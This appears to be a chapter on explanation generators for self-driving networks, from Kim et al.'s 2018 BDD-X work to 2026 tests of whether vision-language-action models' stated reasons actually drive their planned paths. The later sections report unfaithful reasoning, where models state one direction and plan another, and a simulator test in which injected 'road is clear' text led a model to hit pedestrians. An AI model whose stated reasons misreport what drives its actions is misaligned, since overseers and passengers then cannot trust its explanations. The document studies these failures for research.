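Kim and Canny's filtered heat maps showed which parts of the road scene affected a steering network, but a passenger would have had to watch the maps to learn this. Kim and colleagues also pointed out in 2018 that, unlike a sentence about slowing down for a red light, a map does not tie a particular action to a particular cause. They therefore built a system that writes what the car is doing and why.

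"Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles" connects the explanation generator to the driving network through the attention map. It compares the sentences generated with a tight connection, a loose one and none at all. None of the Berkeley group's other systems allows such a direct comparison between explanations with and without a tie to the model's internal state.

### Reasons from an imagined driving instructor

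The training sentences come from the Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation dataset (BDD-X), which Kim and colleagues collected for this system. It contains 6,984 dashcam videos of human driving, each about 40 seconds long, for a total of 77 hours. Most show city streets, during the day and at night, in varied weather.

Mechanical Turk workers who knew US driving rules watched the videos and imagined they were driving instructors. They marked the start and end of each action, then typed a description of it in one box and the reason for it in another. The dataset has 26,228 of these annotations, just under four per video. In one video, the car moves into the left lane "because the school bus in front of it is stopping" and then stays there to pass the bus.

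Some of the reasons require a lot of inference. One annotator wrote that a car had stopped beside a row of parked cars because there was nowhere to park, and added that another car ahead was double-parked too. Most reasons are much simpler. Counting all forms of each word, "traffic" occurs 7,486 times in the reasons, "light" 6,116 times and "red" 3,979 times.

*X-Blocks* (Zadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that the BDD-X explanations are repetitive. It used language models to sort 16,392 of them into 32 kinds of driving situation. Many were about following other vehicles, obeying traffic signals and keeping to the speed limit, while roundabouts hardly appeared. Most of the sentences also followed a few grammatical patterns, such as a car, a verb, a place and an optional cause.

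This repetition makes it easy for a generator to guess the reason people will give from the action alone, such as slowing down, without using the video. Kim and colleagues had two workers annotate each of 998 videos. On 165 clips, both workers described the action in identical words, and their reasons matched each other with a CIDEr score of 200.72. When the researchers instead used a reason from a different video with the same action description, the score was 136.72, about two-thirds as high.

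Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' reasons are after-the-fact rationalizations, since the annotators had only watched the driving. The researchers argue that the visible evidence still reflects typical causes of human driving, and that a right-turn sign, for example, explains why a driver turned right. Such a sign often does explain the turn, but the driver may also have turned right because home was in that direction, which no annotator could know.

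### The driving network

The controller predicts the car's acceleration and change of course ten times a second. The change of course is the difference between the car's heading and a smoothed version of it. The controller shrinks the latest four frames to 90 by 160 pixels and turns them into features for 240 regions. Unlike the 2017 network, which kept the regions separate, it multiplies each region's features by an attention weight and adds the results. An LSTM and several more layers turn this sum into the two predictions.

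The controller also receives navigational information and measurements of the car's own motion, such as its speed. These inputs seem to matter a lot, since a network without attention had an average course error of 12.1° with a single frame alone and 6.74° with four frames and the extra inputs. The attention map covers only the image, so it cannot show that the controller predicted braking because the car was already slowing down.

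Kim and colleagues wanted maps that highlight only a few regions, because these are easier to interpret. They added a term for this to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\sum_t \Big[ (\hat{a}_t - a_t)^2 + (\hat{c}_t - c_t)^2 \Big] + \lambda_c \sum_t H(\alpha_t), \qquad H(\alpha_t) = -\sum_i \alpha_{t,i} \log \alpha_{t,i}$$

Here $a_t$ and $c_t$ are the human driver's acceleration and change of course, and the same letters with hats are the controller's predictions. $H$ is the entropy of the attention map, which measures how spread out the weights are. It ranges from 0, when one region has all the weight, to $\log 240 \approx 5.5$, when all 240 regions have equal weight. A larger $\lambda_c$ therefore produces a sparser map but worse driving predictions.

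| $\lambda_c$ | Acceleration error (m/s²) | Course error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.29 | 6.06° |
| 10 | 2.33 | 6.10° |
| 100 | 2.68 | 6.17° |
| 1,000 | 5.02 | 6.94° |

Kim and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as slight. This is fair up to $\lambda_c = 100$, where the acceleration error is 17% higher and the course error is 2% higher than with no entropy term. At $\lambda_c = 1{,}000$, the acceleration error more than doubles.

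Even the lowest acceleration error is surprisingly large, given that a car going from a standstill to 100 km/h in ten seconds averages 2.8 m/s². Unless the paper gives the wrong unit, the controller's predictions were often far from what the driver did. The sentences were supposed to explain this controller, but they were trained and scored using human explanations of the driver's actions.

### Three ways to connect the sentence to the controller

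The researchers trained the controller first, then froze it and trained the explanation generator. The generator could therefore not change the driving predictions, and had to work from image features the controller had learned for driving.

The generator receives the full video segment that an annotator marked as one action. For each frame, it gets a weighted sum of the region features, along with the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course. It computes new weights over the frames for each word, so it might draw mostly on an early frame for "light" and a later one for "pedestrian".

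The text generator writes the description and the reason as one sequence, with a marker between them. When it starts the reason, its running summary already contains something like "the car slows down". The experiment with borrowed reasons showed that this is a useful clue to what the reason will be, even without the video.

The generator needs the whole action as input, so it produces the explanation after the car has acted. *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, a survey by Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021), cites user studies in which explanations increased trust more when they came before the car acted.

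The three versions of the generator differ in how they weight the image regions:

- The strongly aligned version has no map of its own. It reuses the weighted sums that the controller computed for driving, so if the controller gave almost no weight to a bush, the generator receives almost nothing about the bush.
- The weakly aligned version computes its own map, but training penalises it for departing from the controller's.
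- The unaligned version also computes its own map, without a penalty. Kim and colleagues call its sentences rationalizations.

The penalty in the weakly aligned version is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. With $\alpha^c$ for the controller's map and $\alpha^j$ for the generator's, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_a = \lambda_a \sum_t \sum_i \alpha^c_{t,i} \log \frac{\alpha^c_{t,i}}{\alpha^j_{t,i}}.$$

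Suppose a frame has only three regions: the car ahead, a traffic light and a bush. The controller gives them weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the generator gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. For this frame, the divergence is

$$0.7 \log \frac{0.7}{0.2} + 0.2 \log \frac{0.2}{0.2} + 0.1 \log \frac{0.1}{0.6} \approx 0.88 + 0 - 0.18 = 0.70.$$

With $\lambda_a = 10$, the value the researchers used, this frame adds about 7 to the training loss. It would add nothing if the two maps were identical.

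The divergence mainly penalizes the generator for neglecting regions that matter in the controller's map. If the generator's weights were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the divergence would be only about 0.20, although the bush would still have three times its weight in the controller's map. The generator can therefore draw on extra regions with little penalty, provided it keeps a good share of its weight on the car. Kim and colleagues did not report how closely the two maps matched after training, so it is hard to know how loose the weak alignment was in practice.

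Even a perfect match would only ensure that the controller and the generator weight the same regions. Each region has 64 features, which the two networks can use differently. If a region contains both a red light and the back of a stopped lorry, the controller might predict a stop because of the lorry, while the generator writes "because the light is red".

### Scores against the human reasons

The researchers scored the generated reasons against the annotators' reasons with BLEU-4, METEOR and CIDEr-D, a variant of CIDEr that is harder to inflate by repeating words. They also tested S2VT, an existing video-captioning system that does not receive the controller's predictions. *Driving Behavior Explanation with Multi-level Fusion* (Ben-Younes, Zablocki and colleagues, 2020) later added a baseline that gives the reason "because the light is red" for every clip.

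| Source of the reason | $\lambda_c$ | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "because the light is red" | – | 5.85 | 10.74 | 59.50 |
| S2VT captioning | – | 6.33 | 11.19 | 53.35 |
| Unaligned | 0 | 6.52 | 12.04 | 61.99 |
| Strongly aligned | 0 | 7.00 | 12.08 | 62.24 |
| Strongly aligned | 10 | 6.76 | 12.23 | 63.36 |
| Strongly aligned | 100 | 7.07 | 12.23 | 66.09 |
| Weakly aligned | 0 | 6.97 | 12.14 | 64.19 |
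| Weakly aligned | 10 | 6.95 | 12.34 | 68.56 |
| Weakly aligned | 100 | 7.28 | 12.24 | 69.52 |

All six aligned versions scored higher than the unaligned one on every measure, and Kim and colleagues concluded that alignment generally improves the explanations. On CIDEr-D, the best weakly aligned version scored 7.5 points higher than the unaligned one, and the best strongly aligned version scored 4.1 points higher.

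But these comparisons change both the alignment and the controller. The aligned versions do best when explaining a controller trained with $\lambda_c = 100$, while the unaligned version explains one trained with $\lambda_c = 0$. When all three explain a controller trained with $\lambda_c = 0$, strong alignment adds only 0.25 points and weak alignment 2.2. Most of the improvement therefore appeared only with the sparser controllers. The researchers did not report results for an unaligned generator with a sparse controller. It might have improved too, since changing $\lambda_c$ can change the image features and predictions that every version receives.

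Chance could account for gaps as small as 0.25 or 2.2 points. Ben-Younes and colleagues trained a later model of their own on BDD-X three times from different random starting points, and its CIDEr-D score had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Kim and colleagues report one score per version, with no measure of this variation. Their models may have varied less or more, but a rerun could easily have changed the order of the versions at $\lambda_c = 0$.

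The constant sentence is an even bigger problem for these results. It does not depend on the video, yet it scores higher on CIDEr-D than the captioning system and only 2.5 points lower than the unaligned generator. The best aligned version scores 10 points higher than the constant sentence.

"Because the light is red" scores so well partly because CIDEr-D rewards exact matches heavily. On the scale used here, a sentence identical to its reference can score 1,000. If this explanation exactly matched the annotator's reason for 6% of the clips and shared nothing with the reasons for the rest, it would average about 60. Users would soon ignore it, though, if they heard it in every situation, including at roundabouts and in traffic jams.

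### The judges' ratings

Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate the sentences for 250 randomly chosen stretches of video, comparing the unaligned version with both aligned versions at $\lambda_c = 100$. Three judges rated each sentence from 1 (correct and specific) to 4 (major error), and the researchers counted it as correct if at least two judges gave it a 1 or a 2. The judges rated reasons and descriptions separately, so that a good description could not make up for a poor reason.

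| Version | Correct reasons | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly aligned | 66.0% | 93.5% |
| Unaligned | 64.0% | 92.8% |
| Strongly aligned | 62.4% | 90.8% |

All three versions described what the car was doing much better than they explained why. In each version, at least a third of the reasons failed the judges' test.

The differences between the versions are tiny. The percentages for reasons correspond to 165, 160 and 156 clips out of 250, so only nine clips separate the best from the worst. For a success rate of about 64%, the 95% margin of error is

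$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{250}} \approx 0.06,$$

or 6 percentage points either way, which is larger than the whole gap of 3.6 points.

Using the same clips for all three versions allows a more sensitive comparison, because an especially hard clip affects every version. This comparison depends on the clips that one version got right and the other got wrong. A net difference of nine would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the two versions' results differed on no more than about 21 of the 250 clips. Kim and colleagues do not report how many clips differed, but the number was probably higher than 21, given how often the versions gave different reasons in the published examples.

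The ratings therefore don't show that people preferred any of the three versions. The version most tightly connected to the controller came last, but the ratings don't show that a tighter connection makes explanations worse in people's eyes.

The researchers suggested that the strongly aligned version was rated low because the controller may need to give weight to places where something important could be, such as a spot where there might be a stop sign, and these places may confuse the generator when they are empty. This fits with Kim and Canny's earlier point about roadside bushes. The weakly aligned version also beat the strongly aligned one on CIDEr-D, an automatic score, by 2 to 5 points at each value of $\lambda_c$, which is consistent with this explanation.

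The weakly aligned version may simply have had more freedom, though. It is penalized for moving weight away from the controller's regions, but it can still do so whenever this helps it predict a human sentence. If the controller relied on something people rarely mention, such as the edge of the pavement, this freedom would improve the scores while making the sentences less faithful.

### Whose reasons the sentences matched

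One published example shows how hard it is to judge these explanations by comparing them with a person's. The car in the clip slows down, and Kim and colleagues report that the controller's attention was on the vehicle in front. The weakly aligned version produced "because the car in front is moving slowly", the strongly aligned version "because the car in front has stopped", and the unaligned version "because it's turning to the right".

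The researchers present this as a case where alignment helped, since the unaligned version had missed the vehicle in front. But the human annotator's reason for slowing down was "in preparation of a turn", so the unaligned sentence would score higher on a reference-based metric. If the controller predicted braking because of the vehicle in front, the less faithful explanation would get the higher score.

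The two aligned sentences also disagree about whether the vehicle in front was moving slowly or had stopped, even though both versions gave weight to the right object, at least according to the controller's map. The researchers could have tested whether the vehicle mattered by masking it and running the controller again.

In another clip, the car is standing still, and the annotator wrote that it was waiting for the traffic ahead to move. The weakly aligned version generated an explanation citing stopped traffic, and the strongly aligned version generated one citing a stopped car in front. The unaligned version produced a sentence saying that the car was parked in the left lane. The aligned sentences are clearly better for a passenger. They may also be more faithful, but a controller that predicted no movement because its speed reading was zero could have produced the same sentences.

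All the scores and ratings measure agreement with someone watching a human driver. A faithful explanation would therefore score badly whenever the controller's prediction differed from the driver's action. Suppose the driver brakes for a pedestrian, but the controller fails to respond to the pedestrian and predicts acceleration because the light is green. "Because the light is green" would explain the prediction faithfully, and an engineer would want that sort of explanation, but judges watching the car brake would mark it as a major error.

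To use human reasons in this way, Ben-Younes and colleagues explicitly assume that a network that learns to imitate a human driver makes its decisions for the same reasons as the driver. They had no annotations of why their own model made its decisions, so they used the human reasons as a substitute. The assumption is a reasonable starting point, because a network that reliably stops at red lights probably responds to something about them. But similar behaviour can have different causes. A driver may brake for a red light while the network predicts braking from the brake lights of the car ahead, and on most roads their braking would match.

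Kim and colleagues wrote that biasing the explanations towards the controller's state makes them more plausible to people, and called this "a good sign". It suggests that the controller's attention map contains useful information about what people will mention. This is unsurprising, because a network trained to imitate drivers should learn to give weight to cars and traffic lights. Any competent driving network's map might have brought the same benefit. Kim and colleagues could have tested this by aligning the generator with the map of a separately trained controller. If the scores had risen as much, the improvement would have had little to do with the particular controller that the sentences were supposed to explain.

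Later descriptions of the system differ in how closely they tie the text to the controller. XAITK's *Explainable AI self-driving controller* keeps the group's term "introspective". *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a systematic review, classifies its text as "auxiliary explanations" because a second model learns to predict it. Both descriptions fit the design because the aligned generators use the controller's attention, but a separate network chooses the words. Zablocki and colleagues warn that explanations produced after the fact may be optimised to persuade users rather than to show how a system works. The researchers trained this generator to predict what an observer would write, which can have much the same effect.

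### Attention without the causal filter

In their introduction, Kim and colleagues define introspective explanations as those that represent causal relationships between a system's input and its behaviour. They argue that the regions in the controller's map directly influence its output, so a generator must attend to those regions to give an introspective explanation. But later in the paper they acknowledge that regions in an unfiltered map may have no causal effect on the controller. They could have checked this with the masking filter, which two of them had developed a year earlier, but they left combining it with the sentences for future work.

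The omission matters most for the strongly aligned version, because it gets image information only through the controller's weighted sums. Kim and Canny's filter had discarded about 60% of the highlighted blobs in two earlier datasets. If the 2018 maps were similar, much of what the generator received came from regions that made little difference to the predictions when masked one at a time. The entropy term makes the map smaller but does not test whether the remaining regions affect the output.

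Kim's doctoral thesis, *Explainable and Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles*, presents the methods in separate chapters. In the abstract, Kim describes the causal filter as part of the work on visual explanations, and says that aligning the attention maps grounds the written explanations in the parts of the scene that mattered to the controller.

Testing the generated reasons by masking parts of the video would have taken a lot of computing, because a 40-second video at ten frames a second has 400 frames, each with its own highlighted regions to mask. The researchers could have started with a few hundred clips, as they did for the human ratings. For each reason that mentioned a visible object, they could have masked that object and recorded whether the predicted acceleration or course changed.

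## Driving models after 2018 that take advice and state reasons

The 2018 generator produced its sentence after the controller had predicted the car's motion, so rewording the sentence could not change the driving. *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles* (Kim, Misu and colleagues, 2019) describes a controller that instead uses a sentence of advice, along with the dashcam video, to predict speed and steering. Kim did the work as an intern at the Honda Research Institute, with Canny and three Honda researchers.

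The researchers wanted to correct a weakness of networks that imitate drivers. Such a network gives weight to whatever best predicts what the driver does, and a stop light often predicts braking better than a pedestrian does. They found that their models gave pedestrians too little attention as a result. They called the input "advice" rather than commands because a passenger may not be watching the road, and the controller should stay in charge.

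### Advice written from recordings

The Honda Research Institute-Advice Dataset (HAD) has 5,675 clips, about 32 hours of driving around San Francisco. As with BDD-X, annotators watched each clip from the viewpoint of a driving instructor. They described what the driver was doing (25,549 sentences) and what the driver should pay attention to (20,080 sentences). The researchers then turned the descriptions of the driver's actions into instructions, so "The driver went straight and stopped at an intersection" became "Go straight and stop at an intersection".

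The instructions describe what the driver did in these clips, so they give the controller part of the answer it has to predict. Nobody was advising the driver during the recordings.

An LSTM converts the advice into a list of numbers, $u$, with one number for each feature of an image region. The controller multiplies each region's features by $u$, number by number, which lets a sentence about pedestrians affect the attention map. It multiplies by $u$ again after applying the attention weights:

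$$c_{t,i} = \alpha_{t,i}\, x_{t,i} \odot u$$

The second multiplication is for advice such as "go straight", which doesn't point to any object in the scene.

Passengers won't always give advice, so the researchers also trained the controller on copies of the clips with a marker for "no advice". In some versions they penalized any difference between the attention maps with and without advice. They called this "internalizing" the advice, meaning that the network should learn to attend to pedestrians even when nobody mentions them.

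| Advice in training | Advice in testing | Median speed error (km/h) | Median steering error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.98 | 3.92° |
| What to do | What to do | 4.25 | 3.53° |
| What to attend to | What to attend to | 3.28 | 3.78° |
| What to attend to | None | 3.55 | 4.01° |
| What to attend to, internalized | None | 3.36 | 3.96° |

Advice on what to do increased the speed error from 3.98 to 4.25 km/h, although Kim and colleagues write that all their advice-taking models predicted the controls better than models without advice. Advice on what to attend to reduced the error by 0.70 km/h. When the researchers withheld this advice in testing, 0.43 km/h of that gain remained, or 0.62 km/h with internalization. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on sentences about pedestrians and traffic lights, and less from the sentence the controller receives on the road.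 Switching to a better image network, Inception v3, helped more than either kind of advice, cutting the speed error from 3.78 to 2.89 km/h with both kinds in use.

### Changing the words to see whether the driving changes

Unlike a justification written afterwards, advice comes before the prediction, so researchers can test directly whether it affects the steering. They can keep the video the same, change "turn left" to "turn right", and check whether the predicted steering changes to match.

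The 2019 experiments compared giving the controller no advice with giving it advice that matched what the driver had done. This comparison shows that the advice had some effect, but not that its meaning did. The researchers did not report giving the controller advice that contradicted the driver's actions.

*Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2020) combined advice with generated explanations. The system learns from human advice to describe what it sees and choose a response, as in "I see a pedestrian crossing, so I stop". It then predicts the controls to match. Its attention map covers whole objects instead of grid cells. The researchers report that it matched or outperformed earlier systems at predicting the controls and generating explanations.

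Like a BDD-X annotation, the sentence contains an action and a reason, but it is also claimed to come before the controls. If the controls depend on the sentence, replacing "a pedestrian crossing" with "a clear road" should make the car less likely to stop. In 2025 and 2026, several groups ran this kind of test on much larger models.

### Models that write the reason first

These newer models are vision-language models, which are networks trained on large collections of images and text. Developers then train them further to plan a path, a series of points the car should reach over the next few seconds. Many of the models write their reasoning before they output the path, and researchers call them vision-language-action models.

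*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) lists BDD-X among eight earlier benchmarks that combine driving with language. It classifies BDD-X as testing only association, or which reason goes with which action, and not what the car would do if the scene changed. Like BDD-X, NVIDIA's Alpamayo models pair an action with a reason, as in "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side of our lane".

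The reasons used to train these models are often still justifications of behaviour that is already known. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to write reasons for about 50,000 driving situations in the DriveMind dataset. GPT-4.1 received the images, a structured description of the scene, and the path the human driver then took, and had to explain the logic behind that path. Human reviewers checked about 5,000 samples and rejected only two. This is good evidence that the reasons were plausible, but they were not the drivers' own.

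Song and colleagues trained their models to reproduce these reasons and the drivers' paths. They then trained some models further with reinforcement learning, rewarding accurate positions, accurate speeds and the required output format. None of these rewards directly measures whether the reason matches the path.

The Alpamayo models connect the written sentence more closely to the driving path. A language model writes one sentence, and a separate path generator uses both the image features and the internal values that the language model computed for the sentence. The older model, Alpamayo-R1, learned from examples. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer Alpamayo 1.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning intended to make its actions agree with its reasoning.

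*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that some models produce the reason and the path from shared visual features, without making the path depend on the reason. This saves time while driving, but it makes the stated reasons much like the 2018 rationalizations.

### Removing the reason, the images or the car's recent motion

Song and colleagues trained versions of the same model with different information missing. They tested each on 2,800 recorded situations and scored the first three seconds of the planned path. The open-loop score compares the path with the human driver's, while the closed-loop score comes from a simulation in which the car follows its own plan. "Motion and route" in the table means the car's current speed, its recent positions and its navigation goal, which the model receives as text.

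| Model | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route, written reason | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| No written reason | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No written reason and no images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| No motion or route | 54.56 | 79.19 |
| First model, with the decision in its reason replaced | 92.39 | 92.17 |
| First model, with images from a contradictory scene | 92.36 | 92.27 |

For the fifth row, the researchers replaced the decision in the model's reason with an incompatible one from another situation, then let the model go on to generate the path. The scores hardly changed, though a model that followed its written decisions should have done much worse.

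But a model given no images did just as well as one given them, which suggests that a car's speed and recent positions are usually enough to predict its next three seconds. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles the moments when a reason matters most, such as when a child runs into the road.

In another experiment, Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent motion, so that a history of merging left became a history of merging right. The planned path also reversed, but the written reason still fitted the images, so in every output they inspected, the model gave a reason for going one way and planned a path the other way. The altered history had determined the direction of the path, but the reason did not reflect this.

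### Replacing the reason while the car drives

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber tested three models in CARLA, a driving simulator. They first measured agreement, meaning how often a model's stated reason matched its action on whether to speed up, slow down or hold speed. ORION had the highest agreement, between 74% and 100% depending on the scenario and distance. Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell as low as 13% when it approached a stopped car, partly because the Alpamayo models tended to brake early and then crawl forward while still writing that they should slow down.

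The researchers then replaced ORION's text at every step on an empty road with a piece of reasoning that had come before braking in one of its own runs. The new text influenced ORION's driving, but not through what the sentences meant. It shortened the distance that ORION planned to travel in three seconds at 81.9% of steps, by 0.437 metres on average. The same words in random order had almost the same effect, at 81.4% of steps and 0.429 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect, at 0.846 metres.

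Its high agreement score must come from something else. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning and the action respond separately to the same images. The 2018 alignment results allow a similar interpretation, since a sentence and a controller can both depend on a red light without either depending on the other.

Alpamayo 1.5 had the opposite combination, with lower agreement but a strong response to meaning. Inserting text about a car ahead on an empty road shortened the distance the model travelled in 5.9 seconds by 20.1 metres, and text about a pedestrian shortened it by 14.9 metres. An instruction to accelerate slightly lengthened the planned path, and reinserting the model's own text left the plan unchanged.

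They also put obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text stating that the road was clear. The model always stopped without the text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The model still stopped every time for a car blocking the lane. Four trials per condition is very few, but the pattern suggests that the text can override the images when the obstacle is hard to see.

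These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads. NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models on real video, and simulated images may have been unfamiliar enough to make the text unusually influential. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their measurements as upper limits.

### Editing the reason and the image separately

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used real driving scenes instead. They edited the reasons of four models and measured how far the planned path moved, averaged over all its points. Even a harmless rewording can move the path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

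$$\Delta_T = d_T - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

If reversing the decision moved a path by 0.9 metres and paraphrasing it moved the path by 0.3 metres, the effect of the meaning would be the difference, 0.6 metres. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. They tested AutoVLA on two datasets, and the table gives its results on DriveLM, which they also used to test ORION. All figures are in metres.

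| Model | Reason deleted | Meaningless filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

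Deleting the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did, which fits the earlier result with ORION's shuffled words. Alpamayo 1.5 responded consistently to all three changes of meaning. Deleting its reason had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it, so an experiment that only deleted the text would have wrongly suggested that the text doesn't affect the model. Perhaps the images usually lead to the same path as the reason, and the text makes a visible difference only when the two conflict.

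Manalu and colleagues describe the connection as weak because even the largest effect on Alpamayo 1.5 was 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is demanding because blanking the cameras removes the whole scene. The rewritten decision still moved the end of the path by 2.1 metres on average, nearly half the length of a car. A false reason should also have a limited effect on a model that relies partly on its cameras.

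In the second half of the study, the researchers used an image editor to remove the object that a model had named in its reason, along with its shadow and reflections, and then ran the model again. They edited scenes for 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA. The new reasons no longer cited the missing object as present or relevant. This is encouraging, since the 2016 bird generator sometimes invented features.

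However, the planned paths did not always follow the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason for nudging right was a stopped truck on the left. When the truck was removed, the generated text changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path stayed about the same. The main text does not report how often this happened.

*Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites an experiment that points to the reverse failure. Small changes to the image altered Alpamayo-R1's planned actions, sometimes enough to cause a collision, while its written reasons stayed the same.

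### Whether the car goes the way it states

Manalu and colleagues also compared reasons with paths without changing anything. They selected outputs that mentioned a move to the left or right and checked which side the path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
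| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

The Alpamayo results are no better than chance. The researchers take this to mean that the stated direction is almost useless for predicting where the car will go, but the endpoint may be a poor measure for these models. A car that nudges right around a truck may move back before the path ends, and a bend in the road could put the endpoint on either side. Measuring the car's position relative to its lane as it passed the truck would be a fairer test.

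AutoVLA's high score also calls for caution because the model receives a driving instruction. An instruction to turn left could produce both a sentence about turning left and a path to the left. The model barely reacted when the researchers negated its written decision or replaced it with one from another scene.

### Conflicting results for Alpamayo 1.5

Chembu and colleagues got a different result. They replaced the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5 with several texts that called for incompatible actions, and the planned path didn't change at all. They tried this on a single scene and present it only as proof that such cases exist. Their result is compatible with Manalu and colleagues' finding, over a much larger set, that the text has an effect on average.

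The three studies also used very different scenes. The largest effects appeared on empty simulated roads, where little in the images called for slowing down. In the crash tests, the text lost its influence once a stopped car filled the lane. The reason therefore probably affects Alpamayo 1.5 less when the images make it clear what to do.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models about causes in driving scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Their main result was that the accuracy of the answers had almost no correlation ($r = -0.1$) with the error of the planned paths. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Even a strong correlation would show only that models good at one task tend to be good at the other, not that any answer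 had influenced a path.

### Training and monitoring for agreement

Some researchers are trying to strengthen the connection between stated reasoning and driving during training. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) supplements the usual reward for an accurate path with a reward for faithfulness, which a separate critic network calculates. It compares this method with several others, including one that bases the reward on substituting other reasoning. It trains on data from the United States, tests on about 20,000 driving situations from Germany, and measures faithfulness with a procedure based on Google's Gemini model.

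Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a model acts on its reasoning, a mistake in the reasoning can cause a crash, as the false "road is clear" text did. A model that ignores its reasoning avoids this danger, but then its reasons don't explain what it does.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking, while the car is driving, whether the model's stated reason agrees with its planned path. This could catch a model that writes "left" and plans a path to the right. It would be less useful with ORION, whose reasons and actions usually agreed even though the meaning of the reasons had no apparent effect on the driving.

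## Were the explanations faithful?

The most direct test of faithfulness is to change the model being explained, or its input, and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. The last column of the table shows which researchers did this.

| System | What the generator received | What training rewarded | What the researchers measured | Did they change the explained model or its input and rerun it? |
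|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird explanations, 2016 | The classifier's image features, the species name | Matching human descriptions; wording that identifies the species | Similarity to human sentences, fit to the species, bird watchers' rankings | No |
| Question answering, 2018 | Image, question, chosen answer | Matching human reasons | Similarity to human reasons, judges' preferences, overlap with outlined regions, guesses about whether the answer was right | No |
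| Phrase-critic, 2018 | Sentences from the 2016 generator, boxes from a separate grounding model | Scoring true descriptions above altered ones | Whether people could see each phrase in the photograph | No |
| Steering heat maps, 2017 | No generator | Matching the driver's steering | Steering error, effect of masking highlighted regions | Yes |
| Driving explanations, 2018 | The controller's image features and predictions; in the aligned versions, attention tied to the controller's | Matching human reasons | Similarity to human reasons, judges' ratings | No |

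The only system with a "yes" did not write sentences. Nobody measured the faithfulness of the other four, so it is unknown how often their text described the model correctly.

The generators' designs give some indication of how faithful the explanations were. Only the aligned driving generators had any information about what the explained model had weighted heavily, and that information was limited to regions of the image.

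### Why human sentences teach plausibility

The people who wrote the training sentences had no access to the network. Let $x$ be everything the writer saw, $w$ the sentence, and $m$ a complete record of how the network reached its output. Training pushes the generator to give each sentence the probability that a person would write it. Since the writer never saw $m$,

$$p(w \mid x, m) = p(w \mid x).$$

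A generator that already has $x$ therefore gains nothing in training from $m$. Even if researchers gave it the full record of the computation, it would do best by ignoring the record and writing what a person would write.

In practice, explanation generators receive compressed features rather than the image itself, so a hint such as a driving network's attention map can help. But the hint lowers the training loss only when it highlights something people mention in their written explanations.

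In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use this kind of system to illustrate the difference between plausibility and faithfulness. They write that training a separate generator on human explanations favors plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. They also argue that people cannot supply better training data, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation.

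For the same reason, they advise against using human ratings to measure faithfulness. They also advise against using human-provided correct answers, because these reflect ideas about what the model should have done. By these standards, none of the measurements in the table's four text rows tests faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject tests of whether explanations help users as measures of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. The same objection applies to the Berkeley experiment in which explanations helped people guess whether the question-answering system was right.

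### Ninety-five approved sentences

Suppose the imagined classifier, which relies on water, labels 100 photographs "western grebe", and the generator writes "because it has a red eye" for each. Human raters can see a red eye in nearly all the photographs and approve 95 of the sentences.

A researcher now covers the eye in each photograph and runs the classifier again. The label changes for 2 photographs, compared with 80 when she covers the water instead.

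A sentence counts as faithful here if removing the feature it names changes the label. By that test, 2% of the sentences are faithful, while 95% are plausible. At least 93 of the plausible sentences name a feature whose removal did not change the label.

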